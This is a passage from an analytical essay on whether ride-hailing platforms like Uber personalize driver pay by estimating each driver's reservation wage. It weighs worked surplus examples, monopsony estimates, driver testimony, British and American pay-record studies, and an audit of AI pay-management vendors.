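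The size of the gain depends on what the platform would have done otherwise. Suppose Rosa will accept $8 for a trip, Sam will accept $14, and two riders are waiting. The platform's surplus is what a trip is worth to it minus what it pays the driver.

| Value of each trip | Pay offered | Trips | Platform's surplus | Drivers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $8 to both | 1 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
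| $18 | $8 to Rosa, $14 to Sam | 2 | $14 | $0 | $14 |
| $22 | $14 to both | 2 | $16 | $6 | $22 |
| $22 | $8 to Rosa, $14 to Sam | 2 | $22 | $0 | $22 |

If each trip is worth $18, the most profitable single wage for the platform is $8. Only Rosa drives at that wage, and the platform makes $10. Paying both drivers $14 would bring in Sam as well, but the platform would make only $4 on each trip, or $8 in total. Personalized offers of $8 to Rosa and $14 to Sam get both riders a car and raise total surplus from $10 to $14, and nobody is worse off than under the single $8 wage.

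If each trip is worth $22, the platform would pay both drivers $14 even without personalized offers, because making $8 on each of two trips is more profitable than making $14 on one. Personalized offers then produce no extra trips and only move $6 from Rosa to the platform. The platform's choice of single wage changes at a trip value of $20, where the two wages are equally profitable. In both cases personalized offers leave the drivers with no surplus, so Sam drives but is hardly better off than if he had stayed at home.

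A legal minimum on pay could also produce the second trip, without personalized pay. If trips were worth $18 and the law required the platform to pay every driver at least $14, both would drive, the platform would still make $8 in total, and Rosa would keep $6. But the right minimum is hard to choose. If trips were worth only $13, the same law would put Rosa out of work too.

The argument has a longer history in consumer pricing. Ceballos, in *Algorithmic Price Personalization*, quotes Google's chief economist, who called price discrimination "largely beneficial" because people pay more if they can afford to. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to wages. People with low reservation wages often have rent due or no other job, so basing pay on reservation wages may mean paying the neediest workers the least.

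Real platforms can only estimate what someone will accept, so people may keep more than the example suggests. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes a study of Liftago, a Prague app that matches riders with licensed taxi drivers. The researchers estimated that personalized fares would reduce riders' surplus by only 2 to 3 percent, while raising the platform's profits by about 8 percent and the drivers' by 13 percent. Drivers benefited because riders paid higher fares. If wages were personalized instead, drivers would be in the riders' position and could lose surplus.

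### Competition and monopsony power

Rosa has no surplus under personalized pay partly because only one platform is bidding for her work. If a rival also valued her trip at $18, it could offer $9, the first platform could counter with $10, and the bidding could continue until she got nearly $18. Neither company would then gain much from knowing that she would have driven for $8.

Monopsony power limits how far companies bid up pay. It also gives them a reason to personalize it. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018) explain in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* that a firm with market power has an incentive to pay less to workers who are less able or willing to leave. How far this applies to Uber depends on how much of this power it has.

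Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, estimates that Uber uses its power to depress drivers' earnings by about 15 percent. His model relies on an estimate that drivers work 4.27 percent more hours when their hourly pay rises by 1 percent, which is a labor supply elasticity of 4.27. In a textbook labor market, an employer facing that elasticity would pay workers 1/(1 + 4.27), or about 19 percent, less than their labor is worth to it. The effect on Uber drivers' earnings is a little smaller once fares and waiting times adjust.

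Other estimates are much higher. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, combined randomized pay experiments among Uber drivers with a natural experiment in access to one competing platform. Access to the competitor cut Uber's implied markdown, the shortfall of pay below what the work is worth to the company, from 68 percent to about 50 percent. Competition helped, but a second platform was far from enough to produce the bidding war that would protect Rosa. The gap between 19 percent and 50 percent is a reason not to rely heavily on either number, and Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, caution that elasticities are difficult to infer from markdowns.

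Fisher does not discuss personalized pay. He used public figures from around 2017 and assumed a single commission rate for all drivers, but Uber has since dropped fixed commissions. If Uber now pays some drivers less because they are less likely to leave, his 15 percent figure could be too low for them. His preferred remedy is a cap on commissions, which he estimates would raise wages by 14 percent. He also finds that minimum wages covering only time spent carrying passengers probably hurt drivers, because platforms respond mainly by raising fares and so lose riders. Dubal objects to the similar guarantee in Proposition 22 for a different reason, which is that it leaves waiting time unpaid.

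Pay can also differ between individuals without holding them to their reservation wage if workers set their own price. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, studied a market where workers bid for jobs. They found that workers kept a significant share of the surplus because employers face search costs and workers are not interchangeable. They also found that applying traditional employment rules would reduce hiring enough to make workers worse off. Neither finding readily applies to Uber drivers, who do not bid and are largely interchangeable to riders.

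### One formula, unequal hourly pay

Unequal hourly earnings do not prove that a company personalizes pay. Cody Cook, Rebecca Diamond, Uber's Jonathan Hall, John List and Paul Oyer (2021) found a seven percent gender gap in hourly earnings among Uber drivers, even though the pay formula did not use gender. They traced the gap partly to driving speed.

This can happen under the old rate card. In an invented example with rates of $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, a driver who finishes a ten-mile trip in 20 minutes earns $14, and one who takes 24 minutes earns $14.80. If both keep making the same trip and wait ten minutes between requests, the faster driver makes $28 an hour and the slower one about $26.12, nearly seven percent less.

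Uber also had no obvious motive to pay women less. Caldwell and Oehlsen, in *Gender Differences in Labor Supply*, found no evidence that women were less likely than men to switch between firms when relative pay changed, so a company would gain little by paying equally productive women less.

Cook and his colleagues wrote before Dubal's article, but their study exposes a disagreement about what equal pay means. An economist would usually say that the faster driver did more work in the hour. Dubal's reply, that Uber chose a structure that rewards speed, treats the two drivers as doing broadly similar work. Her standard of equal hourly pay is much stricter than requiring one formula for everyone, and both the rate card and almost any piecework would fail it.

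### Predictable pay and flexible hours

Dubal's main reply to economists is that efficiency is not the only thing that matters. In her essay for Equitable Growth, she grants that the platforms can explain why surge pricing makes business sense, but argues that unpredictable and personalized pay still violates the expectation of equal pay for equal work. In the example of Rosa and Sam, an economist can welcome the personalized offers at $18 because they produce another trip, while Dubal would object that two people did the same job for $8 and $14.

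She also thinks economists measure too little. In a December 2023 talk, summarized in Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*, she urged researchers to look beyond how much drivers make and study how unpredictable pay affects accidents, health and long-term economic mobility. These harms could be large and would be hard to detect in data on fares, hours and waiting times.

In the same talk, Dubal blamed industry-sponsored research for the belief that workers gain from gig work. Her suspicion is reasonable where Uber's own staff did the research, but it does not refute the economic case. Castillo used Uber's data and found that surge pricing hurt drivers, Fisher used public figures, and Kala used records that drivers had donated.

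Her strongest answer, in the Equitable Growth essay, is that a ban would make companies find ways to keep a flexible workforce on predictable wages. The research on flexible hours does not suggest that this is impossible, and drivers on the rate card could already log in when they liked. More predictable pay may even suit the platforms. In February 2024 Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) examined 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles, using data that Lyft supplied. It found that drivers' weekly hours on Lyft rose by 8.6 to 33.3 percent, they earned more per hour, and Lyft's own earnings did not fall. The effects were larger for drivers who were less tolerant of uncertainty. But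 Lyft's guarantee is a share of fares, not an hourly wage, so a driver with no passengers still earns nothing. The researchers see it as an alternative to minimum-pay laws.

Paying drivers for every hour on the app, as Dubal wants, makes it harder to let them choose their hours. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that when Uber raised fares, drivers worked more hours but spent less of that time carrying passengers, so hourly earnings returned roughly to where they had started. To raise hourly pay permanently, a platform has to limit how many people drive. After New York City set a pay standard in 2019, aimed at an average of $17.22 an hour after expenses, Uber and Lyft stopped taking on new drivers and restricted access to their apps at quiet times, so existing drivers could not always choose when to work. Hall reports that average earnings rose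 by about 9 percent, riders waited less and the number of trips kept growing.

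## The evidence on whether pay is set person by person

There is good evidence that platform pay is variable and opaque, and some evidence that drivers get different offers for the same trip. There is less evidence, all of it indirect, that a platform sets those offers by estimating each driver's reservation wage. These three claims are distinct, though people often conflate them. A company can keep its pay formula secret and still treat all drivers alike, and a company running an experiment can offer two drivers different amounts at random without estimating what either would accept.

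### Drivers' testimony and Uber's denials

Dubal did her fieldwork among drivers who were organizing, so drivers with grievances were probably overrepresented. This barely weakens the claim that pay is opaque, since drivers without grievances can't see Uber's formula either. It would matter more if she had tried to estimate how many drivers get worse offers than their colleagues, but she does not. Most of her fieldwork took place before upfront pricing reached California, so it mainly describes bonuses, surges and dispatch under the old rate card.

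In her article, Dubal says only that companies can pay workers "perhaps for as little as the system determines" they will accept. She dropped the "perhaps" in a radio interview that April, saying that the apps know "how much a worker is willing to accept for a particular ride", according to Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023). Her fieldwork can't support this stronger claim, because drivers could not see what Uber had inferred about them.

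Uber has denied the claim several times. Dubal quotes one denial, from a December 2021 letter to the drivers' data-rights group Worker Info Exchange, in which Uber called suggestions that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded". She answered that there was no way to judge whether this was accurate. The letter is also too old to settle much, since Uber began moving American drivers to upfront pricing three months later.

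In 2023, Uber told Michigan Public that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and that its fare calculation does not use a driver's race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings or prior trips. If that is true, it rules out the most obvious way of estimating a reservation wage. But the statement covers only fares, and Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination also includes bonuses and the allocation of trips. Lyft called Dubal's paper "biased" and said it relied on cherry-picked data.

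Uber faced the question again in Canada in December 2024, before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2024). George Wedge, president of the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario, told the committee that Uber's software calculates the lowest amount each driver will accept, based partly on the driver's "desperation". He did not say how he knew. He added that offers gradually rose when drivers jointly refused low ones. Ordinary dynamic pay would also rise if fewer drivers were willing to work. Jonathan Hamel, a public affairs manager for Uber Canada, replied that a driver's acceptance rate has "no impact". The preceding questions were about whether Uber punishes drivers for refusing trips by sending them less work, and he did not say whether he meant pay, dispatch or both.

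Critics have given more weight to a remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Wray (2024) reported in *Uber Boss Makes Shocking Admission Over ‘Algorithmic Wage Discrimination’* that Khosrowshahi had admitted to changing drivers' pay according to their behavior. Dubal also called it an admission. His full answer, in Insider Monkey's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, is more ambiguous. After explaining that some drivers want long trips, some want short ones and some avoid the suburbs, Khosrowshahi said Uber could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns". This describes a plan to match drivers with trips they like. But he also said that Uber had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023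 denial. He was answering an investor's question without a script, and he did not explain what "based on the driver" meant.

The way a platform matches drivers with riders can itself make hourly pay unequal. *Driving the Drivers*, a set of slides on an economic study of ride-hailing, reports that a platform's algorithm favored some drivers based on the hours they worked, and that these drivers earned 8 percent more per hour than the others. This supports Dubal's view that handing out work is part of setting pay, and it is a case of a platform treating drivers differently because of their behavior. But the slides do not suggest that the algorithm estimated the lowest pay each driver would take.

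### Side-by-side tests

Some drivers have tested for unequal offers by comparing phones side by side. In the best-known case, two brothers who drove for Uber opened the app in the same room and filmed the results for The Rideshare Guy, a YouTube channel. Michigan Public reported that Uber showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more. Dubal cites two videos from the same channel, from April and June 2023, as showing different base pay for the same ride.

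The videos compare offers made to two drivers in the same room at the same moment, who face the same traffic, demand and distance to the passenger. If the trips really are identical, dynamic pay can't explain a difference between the offers. This makes the videos the most direct public evidence that drivers get different offers for the same task.

The videos cover only a few cases, and people are more likely to post a surprising result than a dull one. "Nearly identical" trips may differ in ways that affect the fare. Uber also told Michigan Public that drivers of electric vehicles get an extra $1 a ride, which could explain a small gap if only one of the two cars was electric. Above all, the videos can't show why the offers differ. Uber might have judged one brother more willing to accept low pay, or it might have been testing two prices at random.

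### Pay records from Britain

Larger studies use drivers' own records. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange to collect the data, which Uber must give drivers on request under data protection law. Uber's earlier British formula used time and distance and gave the company a fixed commission. In early 2023 Uber began replacing it with what it called dynamic pricing, under which passenger fares and driver pay vary separately.

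Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, counting all the time drivers were available for work. Counting only time on trips or driving to a pickup, as Uber prefers, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from waiting time, which increased.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips it took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Because it tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, the amount it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent compared with 2020 to early 2022.

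The change also affected drivers unequally. Of the 114 with records for the full two years around it, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and then diverged, although the gap narrowed somewhat toward the end of 2024. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. One might expect the opposite if Uber were paying the least choosy drivers less, although a driver who accepts more trips also waits less and could earn more per hour even with lower pay for each trip.

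The researchers also tested whether pay had become less predictable, using statistical models with more than 60 variables for each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below zero for predictions worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, with an R² of 0.84. One trained on 2022 trips failed on 2023 trips, with an R² of about −54, but one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips.

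So the new pay system made drivers' old knowledge useless, but it wasn't random. A researcher with thousands of trips could learn its patterns within a year, though this would be much harder for a single driver. The good fit for 2024 also suggests that most of the variation in pay came from the trips themselves, but it doesn't rule out personalization. If the standard deviation of pay per trip were £8 (an invented figure), the predictions of a model with an R² of 0.89 would still typically be off by about £2.65, and personal differences could account for some of that error.

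Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused all these changes. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Their records support the claim that pay is variable and opaque, and show that earnings became more unequal, but do not show two drivers receiving different offers for the same trip. The paper quotes Khosrowshahi on targeting trips to drivers, but it puts the phrase "based on the driver" first, although he said it later, which makes his answer read more like a plan to personalize pay.

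### Kala's study of upfront pricing

Kala comes closest to testing whether Uber sets pay by each driver's reservation wage. Her draft, dated April 13, 2026, is marked not for citation, so its numbers may change. She uses records that drivers donated to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group. The records cover 1.91 million trips by 647 Uber drivers in 46 states between January 2021 and June 2025.

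According to drivers' accounts, Uber introduced upfront pricing in six states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September. Fifteen states in the sample kept the rate card. Kala uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pay in states that switched with the change in states that did not. She adjusts for each trip's distance, duration, location and hour, and for whether a surge applied.

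Her test of personalization uses each driver's rejection rate, the share of offered trips that the driver turned down over the most recent three months. The average was 26 percent. If Uber learns reservation wages from what drivers refuse, those who rarely refuse should lose most under the new system. She estimates the change in base pay per trip, which excludes surge payments, bonuses and tips, as:

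change in pay = −$1.27 + ($1.08 × rejection rate)

By this estimate, a driver who rejected nothing lost $1.27 a trip. A driver with the average rejection rate lost about $0.99, or 6 percent of average base pay, and one who rejected half of all offers lost $0.73. A typical driver, making 130 trips a month, would lose about $14 more a month if their rejection rate fell by ten percentage points.

| Estimated effect of upfront pricing | Size | Standard error |
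|---|---|---|
| Pay per trip, for a driver who rejects nothing | −$1.27 | 0.68 |
| Difference in that effect between rejecting nothing and rejecting everything | +$1.08 | 0.59 |
| Pay per trip, separate two-stage estimate | −$0.69 | Not given |
| Passenger fare per trip | −$2.88 | 1.09 |
| Average wait between trips | −1.61 minutes | 0.72 |

The pay estimates are imprecise. A standard error of 0.68 gives a 95 percent range from a loss of $2.60 to a gain of 6 cents, and the range for the rejection-rate effect also just includes zero. One table in the draft marks that effect as significant at the 1 percent level, but the standard error supports only the 10 percent level shown in a later table. The conclusion gives an average loss of $2.41 per trip, which does not match the tables. The two-stage estimate of $0.69 comes from a method meant to avoid errors that can arise when places adopt a policy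 at different times. This estimate supports the finding that average pay fell, but Kala could not use the method to test whether the loss depended on rejection rates.

Kala has other evidence that drivers' pay diverged. After adjusting for the details of each trip, persistent differences between drivers account for only about 2 percent of the variation in pay, but these differences widened only in the states that switched to upfront pricing. When she analyzed trips under each system separately, a higher rejection rate was associated with higher pay only under upfront pricing. She argues that Uber's ability to learn from drivers' behavior was "the only thing that changes post policy".

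According to Dubal's account of the policy, drivers under the rate card decided whether to accept a trip without seeing the destination or the pay. Upfront pricing showed them both, so for the first time they could turn down a trip because it paid badly.

This alone could produce her results. Suppose Uber offers Ana and Luis the same three trips, of similar length and timing, for $8, $12 and $16 (again invented figures). Luis accepts all three and averages $12. Ana refuses the $8 trip and averages $14. She rejects more trips and earns more per trip, although Uber made them identical offers. Under the rate card she could not have picked trips this way. So when Uber switched, pay would vary more between drivers and start to rise with their rejection rates, even if Uber knew nothing about individual drivers. Average pay could also have fallen without personalization, if Uber lowered its offers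 to everyone.

Kala would need to see the offers that drivers rejected to tell the two explanations apart, but her data include only completed trips. She acknowledges that drivers may select better trips and that the missing offers make Uber's learning hard to identify. Her rejection rates also come mostly from after the switch to upfront pricing, which could already have changed how often drivers refused offers. She tried to estimate what each rate would have been without the new system, but the resulting effect, $6.63 with a standard error of 3.97, is too imprecise to help much.

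Kala also built a mathematical model of how Uber might learn a driver's reservation wage, the lowest wage the driver will accept. Uber offers a driver one wage, sees whether the driver accepts, and then makes a second offer. By starting low, Uber can find out who will work for less, but it loses a trip whenever a driver with a higher reservation wage refuses. Starting low is profitable if the share of drivers with the low reservation wage exceeds (P − H)/(P − L), where P is the passenger's fare and H and L are the high and low reservation wages. With a fare of $20 and reservation wages of $14 and $8, the threshold is 6/12, so Uber would start low if more than half of drivers would work for $8. In the model, drivers could raise their future pay by refusing some acceptable offers early on. The model shows that testing drivers this way could be profitable, but it isn't evidence that Uber does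 it.

Dubal defines her term by hourly pay, which may have fallen by only 1 or 2 percent, because a driver who waits less can fit in more trips. The average trip in Kala's sample paid $16.22, lasted 16.2 minutes and followed a wait of 17.4 minutes, which works out at about $28.90 an hour. Taking 99 cents off the pay and 1.6 minutes off the wait gives about $28.50, though this is a rough calculation from averages over the whole period. Fares also appear to have fallen by more than drivers' pay, so Uber may have kept less from each trip, whereas in Britain it kept more.

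Kala doubts blanket bans because of the shorter waits and lower fares, which she attributes to Uber learning the lowest pay drivers will accept. But drivers may also divide trips among themselves more efficiently when they can see where each one goes. If that explains the gains, they could survive a ban on personalized pay, as long as the app still showed drivers the destination and the pay.

### Software sold to other employers

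Outside gig work, the main evidence concerns the software sold to employers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes an audit of 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers. The audit identified 20, or 4 percent, whose products were at high risk of producing algorithmic wage discrimination. Five of these vendors specialize in customer service, four in health care, one in parcel delivery and one in manufacturing, and nine sell to many industries. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most do not show workers the data or reasoning behind pay calculations.

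The audit distinguishes software that sets pay bands or bonus tiers for a whole workforce from software that adjusts an individual's pay, for instance after scoring that person's calls with customers. It names employers that use tools from these vendors, including Intuit, Salesforce, Colgate-Palmolive and Freddie Mac. This is reasonable evidence that software for automated, individual pay is on sale to ordinary employers, and that some large companies have bought products from the firms that make it.

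The audit doesn't report wages at any of the employers it names, so it doesn't show what anyone earned. A company can use software to score phone calls without linking the scores to pay. The auditors often acknowledge this uncertainty, writing that some products "very likely" result in automated wage calculations and that they "suspect" customers use others to make pay decisions. The 4 percent figure is a share of vendors, so it doesn't measure the share of workers affected. It could also be too low, since software companies rarely advertise that their products can cut wages.

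Most of the features the audit describes also reward or penalize performance. That could make pay opaque and unequal, and Dubal would object to it, but it is different from calculating the lowest pay a worker will accept. Articles that cite the audit can easily lose this distinction. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026), for example, opens by stating as fact that algorithms set each American gig worker's wage based on an estimate of how desperate that worker is. The audit is compatible with Teachout and Madoff's view that personalized pay is not yet common outside the gig economy.
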